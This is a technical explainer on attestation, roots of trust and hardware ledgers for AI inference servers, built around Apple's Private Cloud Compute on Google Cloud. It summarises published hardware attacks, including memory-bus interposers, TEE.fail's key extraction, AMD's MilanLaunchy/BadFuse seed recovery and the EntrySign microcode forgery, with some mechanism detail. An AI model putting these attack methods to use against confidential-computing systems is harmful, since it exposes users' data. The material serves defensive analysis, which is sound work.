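# Multi-root attestation and append-only hardware ledgers for AI inference fleets

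## Attestation, roots of trust and the fleets they protect

Multi-root attestation and append-only hardware ledgers are two security measures for inference fleets, the groups of servers that run an AI model to answer users' requests. Attestation is a statement about a machine's software and configuration, signed by the machine's hardware, that a remote party can check. Under multi-root attestation, the checking party accepts a component only if security chips from at least two independent vendors back the statement about its software. A hardware ledger is a record of every machine or component admitted to a fleet, kept so that nobody can alter past entries unnoticed. Both measures are meant to counter supply-chain attacks, which tamper with hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) or keys before or during delivery to the party that relies on them. Apple announced both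 in June 2026, when it extended Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, to Google's data centres.

### Who can read a prompt on a server

A messaging service can deliver messages without being able to read them, but an AI service has to compute on the text. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system of that name, explains that a large model needs the request and the accompanying personal data unencrypted. That rules out end-to-end encryption of the kind messaging services use, where only the people at the two ends hold the keys. Encryption still protects the prompt from eavesdroppers on its way to the data centre, but a server has to decrypt it, and quite a few people and programs may then be able to read it.

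The engineers' examples are mostly mundane. A new version of the service may log prompts by mistake. A load balancer, which distributes traffic among the servers, may decrypt and record thousands of requests while staff troubleshoot a fault. Administrators can open a remote shell on a live server during an outage, and a ransomware gang that steals an administrator's credentials can do the same. The data center's operator also has physical access to the machines. A provider can promise that none of this will happen, but outsiders generally have no way to check.

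*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an academic analysis of the system, points out that a server that has seen a request could store it, and no cryptographic protocol can force the server to delete it. The server's software has to do that, so the user needs to know which software will handle the prompt and whether anything else can access that software's memory.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory is shielded from the machine's other software. A virtual machine is a simulated computer; one physical server can run many of them under a control program called a hypervisor. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a white paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for this technology, defines a TEE by three properties: unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use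 inside it, change that data or change the code. Those parties can include the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider and anyone with physical access to the hardware. A virtual machine that runs inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine.

The consortium's aim is more modest than this definition might suggest. It wants attacks by the machine's owner not to be "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. It also excludes some attacks from the technology's scope, including long invasive work on the chip and attacks during chip manufacture or while the factory generates or injects the keys. The last two are supply-chain attacks, so anyone worried about them needs protection in addition to a TEE.

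### One attestation from start to finish

Attestation is used to answer the question about software, and it starts with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or configuration, recorded before it runs. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. In practice nobody can construct a second file that gives the same string, so the hash serves as a fingerprint.

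In a measured boot chain, a computer starts in stages, and each stage measures the next by recording a fingerprint of its code before running it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that defines the field's vocabulary, gives an example with three stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then starts it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. A tampered kernel cannot remove its own fingerprint, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran.

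The fingerprints go into protected registers, which ordinary software cannot overwrite. Where one register has to hold several measurements, the hardware folds each new one into the old value. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives the rule, with ∥ for joining two strings end to end:

R(new) = hash( R(old) ∥ hash(measured data) )

If the register starts at R₀ and the machine measures a bootloader B and then a kernel K, the register ends at hash( hash( R₀ ∥ hash(B) ) ∥ hash(K) ). Changing B, K or their order changes the final value, and later software has no practical way to restore the expected one. The machine also logs each event, so a checker can replay the log through the same formula and compare the result with the register. A legitimate update changes the value just as a malicious one does, so whoever maintains the list of approved values has to keep up with every release.

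Birkholz and colleagues distinguish three roles in what follows. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier is the party or program that checks the evidence against a policy. The relying party acts on the outcome, for instance by handing over a secret. With Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the company's technology for confidential virtual machines, one attestation runs roughly like this:

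1. Intel's TDX module measures the virtual machine's firmware into a register that stays fixed for as long as the virtual machine exists. The later boot stages go into further registers by the formula above.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use, so that the machine cannot pass off an old answer as a new one.
3. The processor bundles the register values, the nonce and some other data about the virtual machine, and signs the bundle with its attestation key, a private key that the processor keeps to itself. Intel's name for the signed bundle is a quote.
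4. The machine sends the quote to the verifier, together with the certificates that belong to it. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what holds a given key.
5. The verifier checks the signature on the quote, then the signature on the attestation key, and so on up the chain of certificates to one that Intel issued.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
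7. If everything matches, the relying party releases what it has held back, such as a decryption key or a user's prompt.

One party can fill two of these roles. In PCC, the user's device checks the evidence and then decides whether to send the request.

A successful attestation describes the machine only at the moment when the hardware produced the evidence. It also identifies a program without evaluating it, so someone still has to read the program. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that conventional remote attestation certifies which exact binary is running, but not whether that binary obeys any privacy policy.

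### Why the chain ends in a vendor's key

A valid signature shows only that the signer held a certain private key. Anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and sign a copy of an approved server's measurements. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the key sits inside a genuine processor that reports its measurements accurately. That evidence cannot come from the machine itself, because a fake machine could send the same data.

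The manufacturer can vouch for a chip's attestation key because it controlled the chip when the secrets were put in. Intel fuses these secrets into the processor's silicon. According to Google Cloud's documentation, one protected program inside the processor derives a provisioning certification key from them. A second program generates the attestation key, which the provisioning key signs. Intel issues a certificate for the provisioning key, and ties that certificate to one physical processor. The verifier keeps a copy of Intel's public key, obtained in advance. The protocol doesn't check this key, which the verifier's owner has decided to trust.

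The root of trust is the chip, key and vendor certificate in which a chain of attestation ends and which the verifier must trust without further proof. Birkholz and colleagues define roots of trust similarly, as mostly the components about which no evidence exists, so that a manufacturer or someone else has to vouch for them.

Who controls the root of trust matters a good deal. Google Cloud also offers confidential virtual machines based on SEV, an older AMD technology in which the hardware only encrypts memory. Google's hypervisor manages the virtual security chip that holds the measurements, and Google issues the certificate. This evidence is of little use to a customer who fears either Google or an intruder in control of its hypervisor. With TDX, the measurements and signing key stay in Intel's hardware, and Google Cloud states that a malicious party in control of the hypervisor could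 not forge a quote. The customer then has to trust a chip maker instead of the operator (the company that owns or runs the data centre).

That exchange leaves two weak points. First, an attacker who extracts an attestation key from a single genuine chip, or obtains the vendor's own leaked keys, can sign any measurements the verifier expects. Second, a verifier that accepts any chip Intel certifies will accept one anywhere, including on an attacker's workbench. To address the second problem, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the verifier store the keys of individual devices in place of the manufacturer's key, or that the devices' owner run a separate certifying service that endorses only those devices. They recommend restricting trust in this way because physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. A hardware ledger applies a similar idea to a whole fleet, while multi-root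 attestation aims to address the first weak point.

### Private Cloud Compute, 2024 to 2026

Apple introduced PCC on 10 June 2024. At that stage it ran only on servers that Apple had designed around its own processors, and Apple described the server itself as the system's root of trust. The server used the same security hardware as an iPhone, including Secure Boot, which lets only authorised software start, and the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that guards keys. Apple set five requirements for the system:

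- Stateless computation: PCC may use personal data only to fulfil the user's request, and must retain none of it after returning the response.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical means must enforce the privacy guarantees, which therefore cannot depend on outside components such as load balancers.
- No privileged runtime access: PCC must contain no interface through which Apple's staff could bypass the guarantees, even during a severe outage.
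- Non-targetability: an attacker must not be able to go after a chosen user's data, for example by steering that user's requests to a compromised machine, without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers must be able to verify the guarantees, and to verify that the software in production is the software they inspected.

PCC's non-targetability requirement already covered attackers who tamper with servers in the supply chain or get into the data centre. To meet it in 2024, Apple relied heavily on being the maker of the hardware. It inspected the components during manufacture, checked the servers again on arrival, and issued certificates for keys inside its own chips. User devices would then encrypt requests only to certified servers whose measurements matched a release in a public log of PCC software.

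The extension to Google Cloud took away much of that position. Apple wanted more computing power for what it called the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and the use of tools by AI agents, and it had built its new models with technology behind Google's Gemini family. On 8 June 2026 it announced that PCC would also run on Google's machines, while the servers with Apple silicon stayed in use. In these machines the security hardware comes from three other companies:

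| Vendor | Technology | Role in PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | TDX | Isolates confidential virtual machines on the main processor |
| NVIDIA | Confidential Computing on Blackwell GPUs | Protects data on the graphics processors that do most of the model's arithmetic |
| Google | Titan chip | Helps to ensure the integrity of the boot process and of the hardware platform |

The descriptions of Intel's and Google's parts follow *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's own statement on the project. NVIDIA adds that its hardware supports remote attestation, so that software can check the platform before releasing sensitive data. Unlike the Intel and NVIDIA hardware, Titan is the operator's own chip, so relying on its evidence alone would mean trusting Google to vouch for its own systems.

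Apple's 8 June announcement, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, keeps the five requirements unchanged. Apple counts everything from the firmware through the host's operating system to the application as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure could break the guarantees, and subjects all of them to its transparency rules. The usual practice with confidential virtual machines is to treat the host's software as hostile and leave it out of the evidence. Apple says it included the host because it does not want to rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine, such as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces like timing or power use. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, Apple and Google engineered an open-source host stack together for this purpose. Apple's devices still trust only PCC software that Apple has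 cryptographically approved.

### What Apple said about the two defences

According to the announcement, Apple keeps a "cryptographically verifiable" and "append-only" ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks. For "components that could be abused to exfiltrate user data if compromised", it bases software attestation on "at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors".

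Apple's wording is narrower than it first appears. Apple did not say whether the ledger is public, who besides Apple can verify it, or whether an entry stands for a server, a circuit board or a single chip. In 2024, by contrast, it explicitly promised to make its software log available to outside experts. The two-root rule applies only to components that could leak user data, and Apple listed neither those components nor the vendors behind each of them. The rule also concerns attestation of software, so two vendors may agree on which firmware a component is running without either having examined its silicon. Apple wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping" towards the complete set of protections over a summer preview period, so the June text describes a target at least as much as a finished system.

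Press accounts have filled some of these gaps with claims that are not in Apple's announcement. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reported that the ledger tracks every physical component independently of Google's attestation, that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the chain of verification, and that no other cloud customer keeps such a record. The second claim is a reasonable reading of the two-root rule for the components it covers, though it assumes that the two roots fail independently. The other two claims would need a source.

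In a keynote at the Confidential Computing Summit on 24 June 2026, Ivan Krstić, who heads security engineering at Apple, placed the defences within four levels of security for cloud AI, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 is the conventional service, which protects data mainly by policy. Level 1 adds sealed inference environments that outsiders can audit, with measured boot chains and tamper-resistant logging. Level 2 adds verifiable transparency, anonymous user authentication and non-targetability. Only Level 3, which Apple calls "Frontier Security and Privacy", defends against sophisticated side-channel attacks and hardware supply-chain compromise, and minimises trust in cloud providers and infrastructure operators.

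According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), Krstić argued that most systems in production reach the first level at most. The framework comes from a vendor that ranks its own product highest, so it deserves some skepticism. Still, putting supply-chain defence at Level 3 fits the consortium's older white paper, which left attacks on chip manufacture and key injection out of scope.

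It is less clear whether PCC on Google Cloud reduces the number of parties users must trust. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that the deployment adds independent hardware roots but also enlarges the set of vendors, firmware, attestation systems and supply chains that users must trust. Both can be true of the same machine, because a second vendor makes an attack harder when it vouches for the same component as the first, but creates another way in when it supplies a different component that the prompt also passes through.

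## How one compromised supplier can defeat attestation

An attacker can fool a verifier that trusts a single chip maker by stealing a key, exploiting a flaw in the chip's design, or altering the hardware in a way that the signed evidence does not cover. These compromises differ a good deal in how many machines one success affects.

| Compromise | False claim the attacker can make | Reach |
|---|---|---|
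| Extracting one chip's attestation key | Any software of the attacker's choice is running, protected, on this genuine chip | One chip's identity, which the attacker can reuse on any number of machines until the vendor revokes it |
| Exploiting a design flaw in a processor generation | Old or malicious firmware is current and approved | Every processor of that generation to which the attacker gains enough access |
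| Stealing a vendor's signing key, or compelling its use | A chip that never existed is genuine, or malicious firmware comes from the vendor | Potentially every machine whose verifier trusts that key |
| Altering a component before delivery | None needed: the attestation stays valid while the component leaks or changes data | The altered units |

In practice, one attack can fit more than one row. In a 2026 attack on AMD processors, for example, the attacker exploits a flaw shared by a whole generation but extracts secrets from one chip at a time.

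### Reading keys off the memory bus

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, which it reaches over the memory bus. A TEE encrypts the data before it leaves the processor, so someone who taps the bus sees the data only as ciphertext. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that a tap still reveals which memory addresses a program uses. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), the equipment costs far less than the roughly $170,000 estimated in earlier work. That estimate had made tapping look like a threat only from rich attackers.

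In the autumn of 2025 two research groups published three much cheaper attacks. All of them use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
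| What the interposer does | Reads traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Reads traffic |
| Technologies attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX is Intel's older technology, which shields a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX.

The WireTap researchers extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They then tried the key on blockchain services that rely on SGX. On two of these, Phala and Secret, they used forged quotes to obtain the keys that protect contract data across each network, so tapping one machine could expose data from machines that nobody had touched.

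Battering RAM also manipulates the signals between processor and memory, using an interposer to reach locations that should stay protected, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where most of the team works. The board can stay inactive while the machine starts, so it passes the boot-time checks that Intel and AMD introduced after an earlier attack by the same team. Once switched on, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that this gave the researchers plaintext access to SGX memory and broke SEV's attestation on fully patched systems.

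TEE.fail matters most for PCC on Google Cloud, because it works against TDX. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key, which sits one level above the attestation key. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report. They took the key from a machine with the status UpToDate, Intel's highest level of trust. One forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at that level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by an engineer whose company builds on TEEs.

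The same researchers recovered signing keys that the OpenSSL cryptography library was using inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. These chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but has no effect on a tap on the bus.

The attacker needs access to the motherboard and control of the host's operating system kernel. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time at about 15 minutes. An attack of either length would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit.

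### Why encrypted memory gave the keys away

Encryption is deterministic when the same input always produces the same output. Server TEEs encrypt memory in small blocks, with a standard method called AES-XTS, and the ciphertext of a block depends on just three things:

ciphertext = E( key, address, data )

The encryption includes the address, so the same data has different ciphertexts at different addresses. But if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus both times. An observer cannot decrypt it directly, but can recognise repeats and build a dictionary of ciphertexts for values they know the program has written.

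That turns out to be enough to recover a signing key. Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, a common signature algorithm that draws a fresh secret number k for every signature. The program works through k a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches the matching entry from a small table. An observer who saw the table go into memory can tell which entry comes back out, and so learns those bits of k. Once all of k is known, the private key d follows from the finished signature (r, s), where h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant:

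d = (s·k − h) / r   (mod n)

Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature.

A fresh random value or counter in every write would hide the repeats, but it would use more memory and reduce speed. Chuang and colleagues call the server design a step back from SGX on personal computers, one that Intel accepted to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article from October 2025, names deterministic encryption as the root cause of all three attacks. For Battering RAM, it seems at least as important that the server chips also dropped the protections that would reveal when memory returns altered or outdated data.

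Intel offers an integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it against attacks that redirect addresses. The mode may not help against TEE.fail, which only reads data, and Intel lists both generations as affected. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode updates cannot change the memory encryption engine, so machines already in data centres will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

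### A stolen processor key and an honest GPU

NVIDIA's graphics processors sign their attestations with NVIDIA's own keys. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from theirs, so they did not have to steal any keys.

The attack seems to work because, in the deployments the researchers tested, the GPU's evidence did not establish which computer the GPU was plugged into. The verifier relied on software in the confidential virtual machine for that, and the stolen Intel key let the researchers misrepresent that software. They demonstrated the attack on a programming notebook host and a language model chat interface, both built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs under TDX. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection.

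A user of that chat service could have checked valid signatures from two vendors and still sent the prompt to a machine whose owner could read it. The second signature was real and covered a real chip, but that chip was not handling the prompt, so adding a second vendor would not have protected the user.

### What the chip makers replied

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as something its products should stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves unchanged an earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. In that statement, a response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against physical attackers, so it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces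 no mitigations, for the same reason.

Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. His objection seems fair as a description of what customers think they are buying, since the Confidential Computing Consortium's own definition includes people with physical access among those a TEE may have to keep out. But it overstates what the chip makers claimed in their technical papers, because AMD excluded physical attacks in 2020 and Intel described the limits of its encryption in 2021.

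The vendors also have a reasonable case. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric controls and six layers of physical security, and argues that an interposer attack there would be hard to carry out without witnesses. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a motherboard, and says the attack leaves no trace. These points can both be true. An outsider would struggle to get in, but the customer is then relying on the operator's guards and staff. The move from Google's virtual security chip to Intel's signing keys was meant to reduce that reliance. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, which Intel's customers can demonstrate by identifying the platform certificates they hold.

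The boundary is also less firm than the replies suggest. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes a physical attack that could let an attacker run code on the security processor inside EPYC server chips from the 7003 to the 9005 series. AMD called the attack outside the threat model but shipped mitigations anyway. It may have treated this attack differently simply because firmware could fix it.

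### The root seed of EPYC Milan

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, without using an interposer. Their attacker has full administrator control of the host and can rewrite the motherboard chip that stores its firmware. An intruder can rewrite that chip remotely, through the controller that data centres use to manage servers. With this access, Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which a Milan processor derives all its attestation keys.

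AMD had designed the derivation to solve an older problem. In the first versions of SEV, each chip had one fixed attestation key. An attacker who controlled the machine could reinstall old firmware, steal the key through a bug that AMD had since fixed, and from then on sign false reports that the machine was running the latest version. Updating the firmware did not help, because the key stayed the same.

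With SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the firmware's security version number, which runs from 0 to 255. Each chip contains a random root seed, stored in fuses, which are tiny links that the hardware can burn through once and never restore. When the machine starts, read-only code in the processor takes this seed as s(255) and hashes it repeatedly:

s(i − 1) = hash( s(i) )

Firmware with version number v receives a secret derived from s(v), and the attestation key depends on that secret. Before handing over control, the read-only code erases the values for higher versions and locks the root seed against reading. Suppose version 3 has a bug and version 4 fixes it. An attacker who reinstalls version 3 and takes it over can get s(3), then hash it to get s(2), s(1) and s(0). Getting s(4) would require running the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. The attacker can therefore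 sign only as version 3 or earlier, and a verifier that requires version 4 rejects the report. The processor applies a similar chain to each of three layers: the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode.

All of this assumes the root seed stays secret. Anyone who has s(255) can compute every other value by hashing forwards, including those for versions AMD has not released. New firmware cannot fix this, because its key comes from the same seed.

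Shen and Qin obtained the seed in two stages. The first, which they call MilanLaunchy, exploits a flaw in how the read-only code checks encrypted firmware. The signature covers the encrypted form but not the program that results from decrypting it, which let them run their own code on AMD's security processor. The second stage, BadFuse, exploits the fact that AMD had blocked later code from reading the seed but not from writing to the fuses. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use this write access to recover the seed, which let them forge valid reports for any firmware version.

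Each chip has its own seed, so an attacker has to repeat the work for every chip they want to impersonate. But if a verifier accepts any certified Milan processor, compromising one chip is enough.

AMD and the researchers disagree about how much remains to be fixed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on modern firmware. Shen and Qin agree that the 2021 update, by raising the version number, stopped an attacker who went back to the vulnerable firmware from signing as a newer version. But the flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and Milan cannot refuse old bootloaders, so an attacker can always go back to the vulnerable firmware.

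AMD replied to BadFuse, in a response Shen and Qin reproduce, that no action was necessary because the attacker must first exploit MilanLaunchy. That is true, but it doesn't resolve the problem, because the hash chain exists to contain attackers who have already taken over old firmware, and BadFuse lets those attackers escape it. On Shen and Qin's evidence, the firmware version in a Milan attestation report no longer shows much about what the machine is running.

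PCC on Google Cloud uses Intel processors, so the attack does not affect it directly. But the attack shows how a vendor's root of trust can fail without anyone opening a server. Shen and Qin report that later AMD generations fix the flaw behind MilanLaunchy with an extra check on the decrypted firmware.

### A forged microcode patch

The EntrySign flaw (CVE-2024-56161) allows a different kind of false claim. Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that determines how it runs programs. AMD distributes microcode patches, and its processors should load only those that AMD has signed. Google's security team found that it could make AMD processors from the Zen 1 to Zen 4 generations accept patches that the team had made.

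A signature normally covers a hash of the signed file, so it is only as safe as the hash function. AMD had used CMAC as its hash function. CMAC involves a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can construct different inputs with the same output. Every processor had to contain the key to check patches, so extracting it from one would expose all the others that shared it. The key was also already public. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that the key from an old Zen 1 chip was an example key printed in a publication of the US standards institute NIST, and that AMD had reused it up to at least Zen 4.

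With the key, Google could forge a public key that the processor would accept as AMD's and patches that appeared to carry a legitimate signature. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine, but no physical access. To demonstrate the attack, Google published a patch that made the processor's random number instruction always return 4, with a flag marking the result as invalid so that correctly written software would not be harmed. A hostile patch could undermine a confidential virtual machine by making the processor behave differently from how AMD designed it, even though the virtual machine's own measurements would still be accurate.

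Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024. AMD sent its customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed the problem together on 3 February 2025. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), which covers this flaw and a related one, extends the affected range to Zen 5. It says a complete fix requires a BIOS update from the machine's manufacturer, not just an operating system update.

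According to the advisory, which an earlier post by Solar Designer reproduces, customers can confirm the fix by checking the version values in the attestation report. That check is reasonable on most processors, but on Milan, one of the generations on which Google tested its patch, BadFuse lets an attacker forge those values. AMD handled the two flaws separately, each with its own mitigation, but they are worse in combination.

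Verifiers also have to act on such disclosures. According to a timeline of TEE flaws on the blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable platforms in 2022 still had trusted status months after researchers had published the flaws.

### Keys that leave the vendor's hands

An attacker who had the vendor's signing keys could generate a key pair on a laptop and certify it as belonging to a new processor, without a genuine chip. There seems to be no public case of this kind for Intel's or AMD's attestation keys.

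*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* raises the possibility that a government could compel a chip maker to disclose its root keys. The author believes that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain root key material for every processor they ship, and points to US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The US government issued over 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The author calls the scenario speculative, and it is unclear whether a demand for records could cover a signing key. An attacker would also need to be able to receive or intercept the user's traffic, for which the author imagines a similar demand to the cloud provider.

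Firmware signing keys have leaked. In 2023 a ransomware group published data stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. Binarly, a firmware security company, reported that the data contained private keys for signing MSI's firmware and others for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware a machine loads. Intel responded that manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys and that the leaked keys did not include Intel's own signing keys. The leak therefore affected MSI's products, not every machine with an Intel processor.

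A stolen firmware key is less powerful than a stolen attestation key as long as the verifier checks measurements against a list of approved hashes. Malicious firmware can have a valid signature, but its hash still differs from the approved one. The check offers no protection if the malicious firmware does the measuring, because it can then record any hash.

### Hardware altered on the way

An altered component is hard to detect through attestation because the attacker may not have to forge anything. The Battering RAM paper suggests that someone could fit its interposer to memory modules during manufacture or shipping. A server with such a module would start normally, run the approved software and produce a genuine attestation, because none of the measurements covers the wiring between processor and memory.

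Attackers can also target firmware in transit. Shen and Qin point out that MilanLaunchy lets an attacker implant code in a Milan server that still boots as usual. Owners who never use SEV-SNP's attestation would get no warning from it. The same applies to one series of AMD's Threadripper PRO workstation processors, which shares the flawed read-only code and lacks the versioned keys. AMD recommends securing the chip that stores the firmware, and Shen and Qin suggest rewriting the chip with an official image.

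US National Security Agency staff have intercepted servers and routers being shipped to surveillance targets, installed implants and sent the packages on, according to an internal agency document from June 2010 that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014). The customers received equipment from the real manufacturer through the normal channel, but it contained implants that neither they nor the manufacturer had asked for.

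The best-known report of tampering during manufacture is disputed. *Bloomberg Businessweek* claimed in *The Big Hack* (2018) that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on server motherboards from the American company Supermicro, and that some of the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg has stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly shown one of the boards.

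## Requiring evidence from more than one vendor

Most of the attacks described so far work because the verifier accepts anything one company's key has signed. The protection a second company's signature adds depends on which software each chip can measure and whether the verifier can confirm that all the signatures came from the same machine.

### What each chip can report

A GPU server like those in PCC on Google Cloud can supply signed statements from Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware, each covering different software.

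The Intel quote covers the guest, the software inside the confidential virtual machine. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the processor produces it. Intel's TDX module assembles a report, and the processor adds a message authentication code, a short tag that nobody can compute without the processor's secret key. The untrusted hypervisor then carries the report to Intel's quoting program, which checks the tag before signing. The hypervisor can therefore withhold the report but cannot change it without being detected.

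A quote also records settings that the software hashes do not show. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, lists a flag for debug mode, which lets the host read the virtual machine's private memory. A verifier that compared only the hashes could approve the right program even when the host can read its memory.

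NVIDIA's report lets a verifier confirm that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA part, runs approved firmware and has its confidential mode on. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) trace the report's signature back to a device identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). They had to reconstruct much of this from patents, a conference talk and intercepted traffic between the driver and the GPU, because NVIDIA has published few details. They could not determine which of two security processors on the GPU produces the report, but they argue that this makes no difference to security.

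The third statement comes from the platform chip, Titan on Google's machines, and covers the host's firmware and boot process. Apple needs this evidence because PCC's guarantees also depend on the host's software. In *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale*, a talk about Google's attestation framework, Koch cautioned that hardware roots of trust can attest to firmware, which is only one part of a platform's integrity. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla describe Titan's role in PCC only in general terms, so it is unclear which firmware Titan measures there and whether it provides any evidence about the guest or the GPU.

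### Tying the evidence to one machine and one session

Three statements with valid signatures can come from three different machines. In the TEE.fail attack, the researchers used an NVIDIA report from another computer. The verifier therefore has to establish that the statements are recent, that they come from the same machine, and that the user's prompt will go to that machine.

Published designs do this with a small field in the Intel quote called the report data. It holds 64 bytes of the guest's choosing, and Kostal and colleagues give a nonce, a public key or a hash of a larger block of data as possible contents. An exchange that uses all three could run as follows:

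1. The verifier sends a fresh nonce, n.
2. The guest generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory. The public key is K.
3. The guest passes n to the GPU, which puts it in its report and signs the result, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Call the signed GPU report G.
4. The guest computes hash( n ∥ K ∥ G ) and places it in the report data. The processor then signs the quote.
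5. The verifier checks both signatures and both sets of measurements, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the quote.
6. The user's device encrypts the prompt with K.

Each of these values prevents a different substitution. Without n, the operator could replay a quote recorded before it changed the software. Without K, an attacker on the network could forward a genuine quote with their own public key, and the user would encrypt the prompt to the attacker. Without G, a report from any genuine GPU would pass verification.

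*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts NVIDIA's report in the quote in this way, along with details about the machine. Its system also requires all later attestation requests from a virtual machine to come from the same IP address. This makes it harder to start a copy of the machine's encrypted disk elsewhere, but an IP address is weak evidence of which physical server is being used.

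The prompt must also reach the GPU without the host reading it. NVIDIA's GPUs use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard by which a device proves its identity and sets up an encrypted connection. The GPU's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, negotiates a secret with the GPU, and both sides derive the keys for their later traffic from it. The encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out, so the host's operating system carries only ciphertext.

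Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that this session ties the attested GPU to everything the guest later sends. They checked their attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. Their threat model excludes physical attacks, including taps on the memory bus and swapped GPUs.

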